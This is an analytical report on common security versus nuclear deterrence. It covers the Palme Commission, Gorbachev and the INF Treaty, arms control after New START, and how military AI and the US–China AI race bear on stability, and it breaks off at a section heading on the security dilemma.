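# Common Security and Deterrence Between Great Powers in the Age of AI

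## Nuclear rivals and military AI: the background

Deterrence and common security are two views of how states with nuclear weapons can avoid destroying one another. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain, mainly through retaliation in the case of nuclear powers. Common security, set out in 1982 by a commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, is the view that a state's safety depends on its adversary also being safe, so each must seek security with the other. The debate between these views developed around missiles, bombers and submarines, and now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces use AI in weapons, in intelligence work and in some of the systems around their nuclear forces, and the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI.

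Both views start from the fact that no government stands above states. A state that fears its neighbour can appeal to allies or the United Nations, but a great power does not have to obey either. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a common authority anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. Its consequence, which they call self-help, is that each state must see to its own safety. States do sign treaties, but they have to enforce those treaties themselves. For example, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces lapsed in February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did. Nobody else could have made either country comply. Governments also cannot be sure what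 a rival intends, still less what its next leader will intend, so defence planners tend to look at what the rival's weapons could do.

### Deterrence, second strikes and stability

A threat can deter by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack would fail, or by punishment, which convinces them that retaliation would outweigh the gains of even a successful attack. Nuclear deterrence works mostly by punishment. Let G be what an attacker hopes to gain, C the damage retaliation would do, and p the attacker's estimate of the probability of retaliation. A calculating attacker holds back as long as p × C exceeds G. Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a small p can deter. If the damage would be a hundred times the gain, any probability above one in a hundred is enough.

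This calculation assumes that leaders are rational and have sound information. But Matt Korda, who studies nuclear forces for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warned in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that some nuclear states are drifting towards authoritarian rule, and that their leaders may neither receive accurate data in a crisis nor act rationally. The calculation also assumes that the alternative to attacking is peace. A leader who believes the other side is about to attack will compare striking first with striking second, and may prefer to strike first even when expecting terrible losses.

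The main difficulty in nuclear deterrence is keeping retaliation likely, because an attacker who could destroy the victim's weapons before launch would have little to fear. Nuclear powers therefore want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. They seek it with submarines that hide at sea, missiles that move by road, and silos too numerous to hit at once. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each rival could retaliate on a scale that would destroy the other as a functioning society, so starting a nuclear war would be suicidal.

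The condition does not require equal arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and Russia's usable stockpile at perhaps 4,400. China stores most of its warheads separately from their missiles, but it may now have placed a few dozen with operational forces, and it is building an early-warning system. They judge that the apparent purpose is to strengthen China's second-strike capability.

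Both schools say they want strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a combination of crisis stability, in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, in which no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear force. Strengthening one can weaken the other. For example, a state that digs hundreds of new silos makes its own retaliation more certain, which should reduce its fear of a surprise attack, but it also gives its rival a reason to build more missiles.

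### From warning to launch order

A threat to retaliate is weak if the order cannot reach the weapons. For deterrence to work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), an American think tank, political leaders must know what is happening, decide in time and get the decision to their forces. Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures that make this possible. In the United States it comprises some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and will cost about $154 billion to sustain and modernise between 2025 and 2034. Its designers follow what specialists call the always/never rule. As Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*, the weapons must always be usable exactly as the president orders, and never usable without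 that order. Speed helps meet the first requirement but can easily undermine the second.

Most of what outsiders know about nuclear command comes from American documents. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* found that China and India have published little about their command structures. The sequence below is the American one, and other states may follow a different one.

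A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine nearer the coast perhaps half that. An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust about a minute after launch, according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The warning system requires agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and ground radar. Meanwhile, officers open a series of emergency conferences by secure link. In the early ones, they assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, the president, the secretary of defence and senior commanders join a missile attack conference to coordinate the response.

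Only the US president can order a nuclear strike, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A military aide carries a case, the "football", with prepared war plans and communications equipment. The president picks an option and proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit". The Pentagon then sends the forces a short encrypted message, which submarines can receive without surfacing because very-low-frequency radio signals penetrate seawater. Bruce Blair, an expert on American command and control, estimated that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after the order and submarines after fifteen, and that nobody could take the order back. After subtracting the time for the mechanical steps from the incoming missiles' half-hour flight, analysts estimate that the president has less than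 ten minutes to understand the warning, hear the options and choose.

The ten-minute limit applies only if a president wants to launch before the enemy warheads land. A president could also wait for the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate afterwards. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves its choice unclear so that no attacker can plan around it. Waiting is possible because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines would probably survive. Critics of prompt launch would give up the option so that a president had to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Either way, a secure second strike gives a leader time to think, and anything that makes it less secure reduces that time.

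### Three questions about AI

This report uses the term AI broadly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) applies it to computational techniques that let machines solve problems that previously required human cognition, such as interpreting images or producing language. Armed forces have many such tasks. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence collection and analysis, advice to commanders, target recommendations, command and control, vehicles that navigate and find targets on their own, and routine office work. Armed forces can also use AI in cyber operations. Much of this work is clerical or advisory, but autonomous weapon systems get most of the attention. Once activated, these systems can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments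 have argued about them at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition.

Discussion of AI and nuclear war often runs together three questions that have different answers.

AI in conventional forces, including drones, targeting software and cyber tools, can affect nuclear weapons too. Su and colleagues point out that AI-enabled conventional arms could strike at a rival's nuclear command system, and that even non-nuclear states could acquire these arms. A country might therefore come to fear for its deterrent even if its rival has not built any more warheads.

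Public debate about AI in or near nuclear command and control tends to start from an algorithm that launches missiles by itself. Governments have found that idea easy to disavow, as Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes, though they have made no formal commitments to renounce it. Kristensen and Korda think it clear that AI already contributes to many command systems. Given the secrecy, they can only assume that it mostly does support work such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring forces. General Anthony Cotton, when he led US Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop". AI can still influence decisions that humans make. Hays suggests that if AI made warning data clearer, more advisers would have longer to confer,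 but he also reports other experts' worry that automated advice at that stage could raise the risk of miscalculation.

The race to build more capable AI plays out over years, largely in private companies, and most of what it produces is civilian, but governments treat it as a contest for power. President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The race could eventually produce superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.) The fear is that a large enough lead in AI could become a military lead that no existing arsenal offsets.

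An agreement on one of these questions can leave the other two unresolved. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement does not restrict the use of AI to find the other side's missile launchers or slow AI research. The questions also overlap. The American armed forces built one group of satellites to carry nuclear orders, but it mostly carries conventional traffic. An enemy who attacked these satellites to win a conventional battle would also cut a link for nuclear orders.

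### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

These questions are arising as the older system of nuclear restraint fails. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons (Drozdenko 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). The previous September, President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides informally keep to the limits for a year. Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. American officials objected that the old treaty did not cover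 China or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more than the United States. China answered that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two larger powers should cut first. No binding limit on US or Russian strategic forces has replaced the treaty. The two sides have also stopped exchanging official figures under it, so each must now rely more on its own intelligence about the other.

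The five-yearly review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended on 22 May 2026 without a consensus document, for the third time in a row. Under the 1970 treaty, which remains in force, most states forgo nuclear weapons and the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The final attempt at consensus failed because of a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Negotiators had already dropped a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

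The shift from two large nuclear powers to three underlies both failures. Perry World House describes the three as nuclear "peers" and doubts that anyone can adapt Cold War arms control to them. China is not yet a peer in warheads. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, and even if China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have roughly a quarter of what either of them has today. The gap in missiles is closing much faster, and China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either rival by the end of the decade. Treaty limits are also harder to balance among three powers. If the United States sizes its force to deter Russia and China together, each of them faces an arsenal larger than its own and has a reason to build more weapons.

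On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement set out no steps towards arms limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), although Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the others make deep cuts before it will talk. Risk reduction is more modest than arms control. It covers measures such as crisis hotlines and notice of missile launches, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) explains, and can leave every weapon in place. Daryl Kimball, a long-time disarmament advocate, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in the Arms Control Association's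 *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and noted that the United States was still not negotiating arms limits with either rival.

In practice, governments have usually combined threat with agreement. New START limited how many strategic nuclear weapons each side could deploy but left both able to destroy each other. Someone who favors deterrence can welcome a hotline, and someone who favors common security can want to keep some nuclear-armed submarines at sea for a long time. They disagree when deterring a rival conflicts with reassuring it, for example when a new system would make one side's threat more convincing and the other side more afraid. AI may produce many such systems, which raises the question of whether rivals should seek stability mainly by threat, mainly by agreement, or by some combination of the two.

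## Common security: the idea, the argument and the Cold War record

The best-known argument for seeking stability mainly by agreement came from the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, which Olof Palme first convened in September 1980. Arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped by then, and both countries were deploying or planning new weapons. Most of the commission's 14 members were politicians and diplomats, and they served as individuals, without instructions from their governments. They included Cyrus Vance, who had recently resigned as US secretary of state; David Owen, a former British foreign secretary; Georgy Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada; and Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat who had helped negotiate his country's treaties with the Soviet bloc. They adopted their report, *Common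 Security*, on 25 April 1982.

The basic idea, as SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) put it, is that no country can make itself secure in the long run just by deciding alone what forces to deploy, because its safety also depends on how its potential adversaries act and react. The word "common" therefore refers to enemies. Allies already have reasons to care about one another's safety, and the Commission's claim was that rivals do too. It set out six principles, which the Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022) reprints:

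1. All nations have a legitimate right to security.
2. Military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between nations.
3. Nations must show restraint in expressing their national policies.
4. Nations cannot attain security through military superiority.
5. Common security requires cuts in armaments and limits on their quality.
6. Governments should avoid "linkages" between arms negotiations and political events.

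Limits on quality restrict what new weapons can do, rather than how many there are. A ban on nuclear tests is one example, because without tests it is hard to confirm that new warhead designs work. Linkage makes arms talks depend on how the rival behaves elsewhere. For example, President Jimmy Carter cut almost all ties with Moscow after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. In *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, Palme (1982) told the United Nations General Assembly that linkage was a mistake in principle, because arms limits need continuity and governments should not treat talks as a reward for good behaviour.

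### The argument, premise by premise

Bahr wrote the first version of the common security idea after Palme asked him in late 1980 to think about rules of security for the nuclear age. *Egon Bahr, (common security idea) 1994* (Spencer, 1994) records his account of what followed. Bahr started from mutual assured destruction and reasoned that if neither side could win a major nuclear war, each side's potential enemy was also its partner in security, because the two would live or die together. This contradicted everything he knew of history, in which states had become secure by beating their enemies. He left the paper on his desk for two months and reread it, but neither he nor the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker could find a mistake. The Commission argued over the idea at length and then accepted it unanimously.

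In the form that Palme presented to the United Nations, the argument runs as follows:

1. A nuclear war would ruin both sides.
2. Neither side can escape that danger by becoming stronger than the other.
3. Each side's safety therefore depends on the other's restraint.
4. So the two sides must seek security together.

The Commission was firmest in arguing that a nuclear war would ruin both sides. It travelled to Hiroshima, heard from survivors and doctors, and rejected the idea that a nuclear war could stay limited. Palme argued that anyone planning a limited nuclear war has to assume that leaders would stay rational under intense pressure, that command systems would keep working and that troops would stay disciplined amid unprecedented destruction. The claim that such a war would escalate is a prediction with little evidence behind it, because the only nuclear attacks in history were on a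 country that could not reply in kind. But the argument holds even if escalation is uncertain, since it is hard to think of a gain that would justify even a one-in-five chance of a small exchange growing into a large one.

The claim about superiority depends on technology. Palme said that a nation would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack however many nuclear weapons it acquired, because no effective defence existed. In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield that would have proved Palme wrong if it had worked. Bahr told Mikhail Gorbachev not to race against it. Gorbachev came to think that the Soviet Union could defeat such a shield for a tenth of its cost, according to *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy*, an account by his foreign policy adviser, Cherniaev. Palme's premise has held so far, but it could fail if one side learned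 to find and destroy nearly all of the other's weapons, which is one reason AI matters to this debate. Even if the premise holds, a country that gains no protection from extra missiles may still gain something to bargain with.

Fear of retaliation can only influence decisions, so it cannot prevent a faulty sensor, a misread exercise or a garbled order. This is the best reply to a believer in deterrence who accepts that each side depends on the other's restraint but argues that fear produces it. Palme's warning that "deterrence cannot be made foolproof" applies most directly to such failures. A state that its rival could destroy by mistake has a selfish interest in the rival having good warning data, firm control of its weapons and no reason to hurry. This part of the argument requires neither trust nor goodwill, and I expect even a hard-headed general would accept it.

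The final step, from dependence to joint action, needs a further premise, because a state that relies on a rival's restraint might still get more of it by threatening than by negotiating. Palme's premise was that stability based on armaments cannot last indefinitely. Small yearly risks add up. If deterrence had a constant 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely varies with the state of relations. Agreements also fail, as the end of New START shows. The important questions are whether rivals run a lower risk by combining deterrence with agreements than by relying on deterrence alone, and whether they could safely give up deterrence altogether.

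### Replacing deterrence or limiting it

Supporters of common security disagree about that last possibility. On a strong reading, common security replaces deterrence. In the best-known statement of this reading, Palme said in his speech that common security "must replace the present expedient of deterrence through armaments". The Olof Palme International Center and its partners likewise hold that deterrence has failed to bring peace and that there can be no common security without nuclear disarmament. *Common Security* (2022), a discussion paper from one of those partners, the International Peace Bureau, goes further and lists the dissolution of military pacts, "especially the NATO", among its aims.

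On a weak reading, common security sets limits within deterrence. Rivals keep the ability to retaliate, but they stop seeking superiority, cut the forces they do not need and avoid forces that look designed for a surprise attack. Bahr held this view. He had derived the idea from mutual assured destruction, and assured Gorbachev that "nothing can happen" as long as that condition lasted. Collins (2024), in *Common Security and Arms Control*, quotes him as saying that common security could not replace deterrence "in a single sweep".

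Palme himself supported both versions, the strong one as his long-term goal and the weak one as his programme for the next five years. In the speech that called for replacing deterrence, he also made military parity the guiding principle and said that his proposals did not require governments to give up their basic convictions. NATO had put nuclear weapons in Europe to make up for what it saw as weaker conventional forces, so he wanted the two alliances to agree on rough conventional parity before NATO withdrew those weapons. He complained that people discussing the report had missed this condition.

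Collins's position is somewhere in between. He thinks deterrence, even if stable for a time, cannot be a sufficient basis for security, partly because weapons keep needing replacement and partly because some future leaders will not be rational. But he describes common security as a process and denies that it is pacifist, since it allows peacekeeping and the enforcement of international law.

Collins distinguishes the weak reading from ordinary arms control by its concern with provocation. NATO defined arms control as stability at the lowest balanced level of forces consistent with deterrence, but two armies can be balanced while each is poised to invade the other. In the 1980s, supporters of "non-offensive defence" wanted to reorganise armies so that they could hold their own territory but not seize anyone else's. This assumes that offensive forces can be told apart from defensive ones and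 that defence is generally the stronger form of war, two assumptions Collins takes from the scholars Bjørn Møller and Håkan Wiberg. If either is false, the weak reading loses much of what makes it different from arms control.

### Similar terms

Several other terms sound like common security and mean something else. They differ mainly in where the threat comes from.

| Concept | Source of the threat | What members do | Example |
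|---|---|---|---|
| Common security | A known rival | Agree limits with that rival | The 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty |
| Collective security | Any member that attacks another | Join forces against the attacker | The League of Nations |
| Collective defence | A state outside the group | Defend whichever member it attacks | NATO |
| Cooperative security | Often no named enemy | Consult regularly and share information | The North Pacific Cooperative Security Dialogue, 1990–93 |

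*What is Common Security?* (Newcombe, 1990) compares collective security to criminal law, because members promise in advance to punish an aggressor without knowing who it will be. Common security suits a world in which everyone already knows who the enemies are, and it has to work before a war starts, because nothing useful can be done after a nuclear attack. Cohen, in *Co-operative Security in Southeast Europe*, distinguishes collective defence, which protects an alliance against outside attackers, from collective security, which deals with aggression among an organisation's own members.

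Cooperative security is the loosest of the four terms. The American scholar John Steinbruner used it in 1988 expressly to distinguish it from common security, according to *Cooperative Security* (2015), a dictionary entry on the term's use in Asia. Yet his main proposal, that both superpowers adopt defensive military postures, is close to what many supporters of common security wanted. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, associated the term with "reassurance rather than deterrence". Cohen applied it to NATO, which he considered its only working example, even though NATO depends on deterrence. Officials who praise cooperative security may therefore mean different things.

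### From Bahr and Arbatov to Gorbachev

Supporters often present the end of the Cold War as proof that common security works. In their account, the idea passed from Bahr to Arbatov to Gorbachev, who made it part of his "new thinking" in foreign policy and then signed the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles.

Bahr told Spencer how he thought this had happened. At a Commission meeting, Arbatov advised him to watch a promising man named Gorbachev. When Bahr learned that Gorbachev was responsible for agriculture, he decided to forget the name, because a politician with that job would have had no future in West Germany. In about April 1985, a few weeks after Gorbachev came to power, the two men met, and Gorbachev explained common security to Bahr as though it were his own idea. Arbatov later explained to Bahr that he had briefed Gorbachev every time he came back from the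 Commission.

Arbatov was well placed to do so, having advised Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev to Gorbachev (The Moscow Times, *A True Perestroika Scholar*, 2010). According to the International Peace Bureau, he similarly claims in his memoirs that the Commission's discussions changed his own outlook and that he then influenced Gorbachev and others. Collins describes another channel, the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed arms control and which brought ideas about defensive forces to Gorbachev's attention. Risse-Kappen argues in *Ideas do not float freely* (1994) that such networks help to explain why Soviet policy changed in the particular way it did, which theories based only on power or on liberal politics cannot explain.

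Gorbachev's principles resemble Palme's. Cherniaev's list of them includes the claims that no state can achieve security at the expense of others and that governments should give up force and threats of force as tools of foreign policy. Gorbachev also dropped the Soviet doctrine that world politics was a class struggle that one side must win. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would make deep cuts in Soviet forces without waiting for the West to match them.

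Cherniaev nevertheless rejects the story about Arbatov. He says that people who credit the Moscow institutes misunderstand what drove the new thinking, and that academics suggested the indivisibility of security only after Gorbachev had begun carrying out his policy. He attributes the change to Gorbachev's fear of nuclear disaster and his shame at the poverty of Soviet citizens. He also recalls that Gorbachev still saw Reagan as the leader of a "hostile imperialist world" when he came home from their first summit in November 1985. This is hard to reconcile with Bahr's memory that Gorbachev had a complete concept of common security when he took office.

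None of these witnesses is neutral. Bahr and Arbatov were crediting their own Commission, and Cherniaev was crediting the leader he had served. Holloway, in *Moving to Globalization*, agrees that the institutes did not give Gorbachev a finished set of ideas, but he counts their specialists among the people Gorbachev drew on. He also notes that the idea that security was mutual in the nuclear age was already widely shared. Gorbachev could have met it in several places. The testimony makes it likely that he heard the Commission's version early, but it cannot show that he would have acted differently if he had not heard it.

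### Rival explanations of the 1987 treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991, under inspections more intrusive than any before.

NATO's missiles are the most obvious rival explanation. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO offered talks and announced that it would deploy new American missiles if the talks failed. Reagan later proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983. The historian Kieninger reports that George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, believed this build-up had to come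 before a treaty, because Moscow would not otherwise give up the SS-20. Gorbachev's memoirs offer some support for this view. The American Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) quotes him as saying that the treaty removed "a pistol held to our head".

Bahr drew the opposite lesson. He thought the deployments made Soviet generals nervous, strengthened them against Gorbachev and forced him to give them money he needed for the economy. Bahr estimated that this delayed progress by two to three years, though he admitted the figure was "pure speculation".

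Economic decline is another possible explanation for the change in Soviet policy. It gave Soviet leaders a reason to change something but did not determine what they would change. Holloway describes the Soviet Union of 1985 as militarily stronger than ever, but with a stagnant economy, lagging technology and a fruitless war in Afghanistan. Gorbachev told colleagues that only disarmament could free the resources to rebuild. His predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, had faced the same problems, and Cherniaev says that both knew how bad things were but kept to the old course. Another adviser, Georgi Shakhnazarov, thought that a leader from the old guard might have reformed the economy on Chinese lines while keeping up the arms race.

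Reagan's views mattered too. He considered nuclear weapons immoral and wanted to abolish them, which set him apart from many of his advisers and allies. Hans Dahlgren, who had worked for Palme on the Commission, later remarked that Reagan and Gorbachev spoke almost word for word like its report. But Reagan had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in a radio address on 17 April 1982, eight days before the Commission adopted the report. The zero option, which supplied the treaty's basic terms, also came before the report, so the Commission cannot take credit for the treaty's design.

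Its ideas do more to explain why Moscow accepted the terms. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Soviet officers had to let American inspectors into their bases. These terms would have been hard to accept for a leader who only counted missiles, and easier for one who believed that Western fear of Soviet weapons was also a Soviet problem.

The timing supports a combination of causes, although there is no comparable case with one of them missing to test this against. From November 1983 until March 1985, the Soviet Union faced both the new missiles and a failing economy, and its leaders did not make a deal. The treaty came less than three years after Gorbachev, who had different ideas, took over. That counts against the view that pressure alone was enough, although pressure may take time to work. Equally, Gorbachev negotiated with the missiles already in place,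 so the episode cannot show that his ideas would have been enough without them.

Shultz's conduct suggests that the two approaches were easier to combine than their supporters thought. He backed the deployments and dropped linkage, as the Commission's sixth principle recommended. In early 1983, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, he brought the Soviet ambassador to the White House for a two-hour talk with Reagan. Kieninger attributes this to Shultz's training as an economist and his belief in getting a steady process going. The policy combined a deterrent threat with the kind of patient negotiation that Palme had asked for.

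The treaty lasted until August 2019. The United States, which had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a forbidden missile, withdrew after Russia began to deploy one. Gassert and colleagues add that both countries felt constrained by the treaty as China, which had never joined it, built up missiles of the same range. The treaty had made the two rivals safer from each other, but it became less attractive to both as China became more important.

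### The 2022 report and AI

Forty years after the original report, the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation published a successor, *Common Security 2022*. Its six new principles are much broader:

1. All people have a right to human security, meaning freedom from fear and from want.
2. Peaceful human existence depends on trust between nations and peoples.
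3. Common security requires nuclear disarmament, strong limits on conventional weapons and lower military spending.
4. Global and regional cooperation and the rule of law are crucial to many of the world's problems.
5. Dialogue, conflict prevention and confidence-building must replace aggression and military force in resolving disputes.
6. Regulation, international law and responsible governance must extend to new military technologies, including those in cyberspace, outer space and "artificial intelligence".

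The 1982 Palme Commission dealt almost entirely with states and their armed forces. Its successors added climate change, pandemics and inequality, which widened the idea's appeal but weakened its original logic. Palme's argument works because two rivals can destroy each other and neither can prevent it alone. Poverty and pandemics are good reasons for cooperation, but they do not usually involve an adversary whose fear is itself a danger.

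The recommendations on military technology follow that logic more closely. The three organisations proposed banning autonomous weapons systems, automated nuclear command and control, cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and attacks on early-warning satellites. They also proposed separating nuclear command systems from conventional ones. They argued that algorithms cannot reliably identify lawful targets, that killing people by algorithm without human control is immoral, and that faster automated systems leave less time to discover a false alarm.

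Of these proposals, the ban on cyberattacks applies common security most clearly. A government that loses contact with its nuclear forces in a crisis may believe that an attack has begun, so its rival is safer leaving those links alone. A defender of deterrence could support the ban for the same reason. Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would help make the ban workable, because an attacker could then disrupt conventional communications without touching nuclear ones, but it would be expensive for countries that have built shared networks.

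Human control over nuclear weapons also serves both sides, since each could suffer from the other's software error. But early-warning systems have relied on computers for decades, so a literal ban on anything "automated" would cover useful tools along with dangerous ones. The proposal would need to specify which decisions a person must make. The case against autonomous weapons rests more on ethics and the laws of war. It would still apply if only one country had such weapons, and a country could act on it and remain as frightening to its rivals as before.

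The recommendations are brief and do not explain how anyone would check compliance, which is a serious omission for software. They treat AI as part of weapons and command systems and do not cover the contest to build the most capable AI, which in early 2022 was not yet a central issue between Washington and Beijing.

### The objection from Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, while the three organisations were finishing their report. They called it "a catastrophic breakdown in common security". A critic would say the invasion exposed a flaw in the idea. Common security involves reassuring an adversary, which is a poor policy if the adversary would attack even when safe. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. In October 2024 its president, Volodymyr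 Zelensky, argued that the country needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance, a remark that Collins quotes as a challenge to disarmament. Sweden, Palme's own country, joined NATO in March 2024 after two centuries outside military alliances.

Russia broke the principles of common security, so its conduct cannot discredit them, though a doctrine about adversaries also has to offer some guidance for when one of them breaks the rules. For border conflicts, the 1982 Commission proposed that the UN Security Council send observers and troops before fighting began. But Palme acknowledged that this needed the consent of the Council's permanent members, and Russia is one of them.

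Another reply is that deterrence failed in Ukraine too. The Olof Palme International Center argues that Russia's nuclear threats show that deterrence is a flimsy basis for security. But the threats could equally show that deterrence works, since the fear of nuclear war helped keep NATO's forces out of the fighting. Supporters of deterrence will also see evidence for it in Russia's choice of target. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally pledged to fight for it, rather than a neighbour that NATO was bound to defend.

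The invasion of Ukraine is strong evidence against using common security to replace alliances, but much weaker evidence against the weak reading, in which it serves to limit the dangers between nuclear rivals. Bahr's argument was about how two nuclear powers could avoid destroying each other, and the war has given Washington and Moscow more reason to limit the ways they might do so by accident. Palme's sixth principle was written for times like this, when a rival's conduct makes talks politically painful. But common security in this form does little for a country in Ukraine's position, which still needs arms or allies.

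### Chinese and Russian uses of the idea

The Chinese and Russian governments now speak in these terms most often. The successor report was launched on 21 April 2022 (Sundström 2022), the same day Xi Jinping proposed a Global Security Initiative, whose first commitment is to "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". In language that would fit the Palme report, China's 2023 concept paper for the initiative calls on every country to take account of others' reasonable security concerns while pursuing its own.

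Some Chinese policy also fits common security. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the 2022 report asks all nuclear powers to make that promise. Other Chinese policies fit less well. Palme argued that accepting parity commits a state to negotiate, because only the parties can define parity. China has been expanding its arsenal, and its demand that the two larger powers cut first, though a reasonable opening position, has so far kept talks on limits from starting. In July 2024 China also suspended arms-control consultations with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, a clear case of the linkage that Palme opposed.

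The Chinese initiative also condemns "bloc confrontation", by which Beijing mainly means America's alliances. The 1982 Commission, by contrast, had members from both Cold War blocs and expected NATO and the Warsaw Pact to negotiate with each other. Japan and the Philippines regard their alliances with the United States as protection against China. If common security required them to give up that protection before China accepted any limits, they could justifiably doubt that it served their security as well as China's.

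Russia's preferred phrase is "indivisible security", which has a long history in European diplomacy and appears among Gorbachev's principles. In December 2021 Moscow used it to support draft treaties that would have barred NATO from admitting new members and moved its forces back to where they had stood in May 1997. A few clauses, such as a mutual restriction on intermediate-range missiles, were in Palme's spirit. Under the European charter that Russia cited, signed in Istanbul in 1999, states may not strengthen their security at the expense of others, and each state is free to choose its own alliances. Russian officials treated the first commitment as a veto over the second, while many Western governments did the reverse.

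Neither promise permits an invasion. Bahr told Spencer that his thinking grew out of treaties that began by renouncing force over existing borders, including borders that one side disliked. Russia rejected that starting point, along with the Palme Commission's first two principles, when it annexed Ukrainian territory. American policy has also moved away from common security, though less violently. Holloway observed that the idea of security as mutual had come under strain in the United States since the mid-1990s, as a more unilateral approach gained strength. A government's willingness to accept limits on its own forces is therefore a better guide to whether it practises common security than the vocabulary it uses. By that measure, few official statements since 1988 compare with Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations.

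## The security dilemma, and whether military AI makes it worse

Common security makes sense only if a state can frighten its rival without meaning to. Herz (1950) explained how this happens in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, which predates the Palme Commission. In his account, groups living side by side in anarchy fear attack, so each acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to fear. Herz called this "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation", and it can occur even if no group wants a war or anything that belongs to another.

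In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) defined a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. He also worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states rarely have such an option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also cut Germany off from its colonies. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but the British often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies were to their fleet.

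### Two games and a trust threshold

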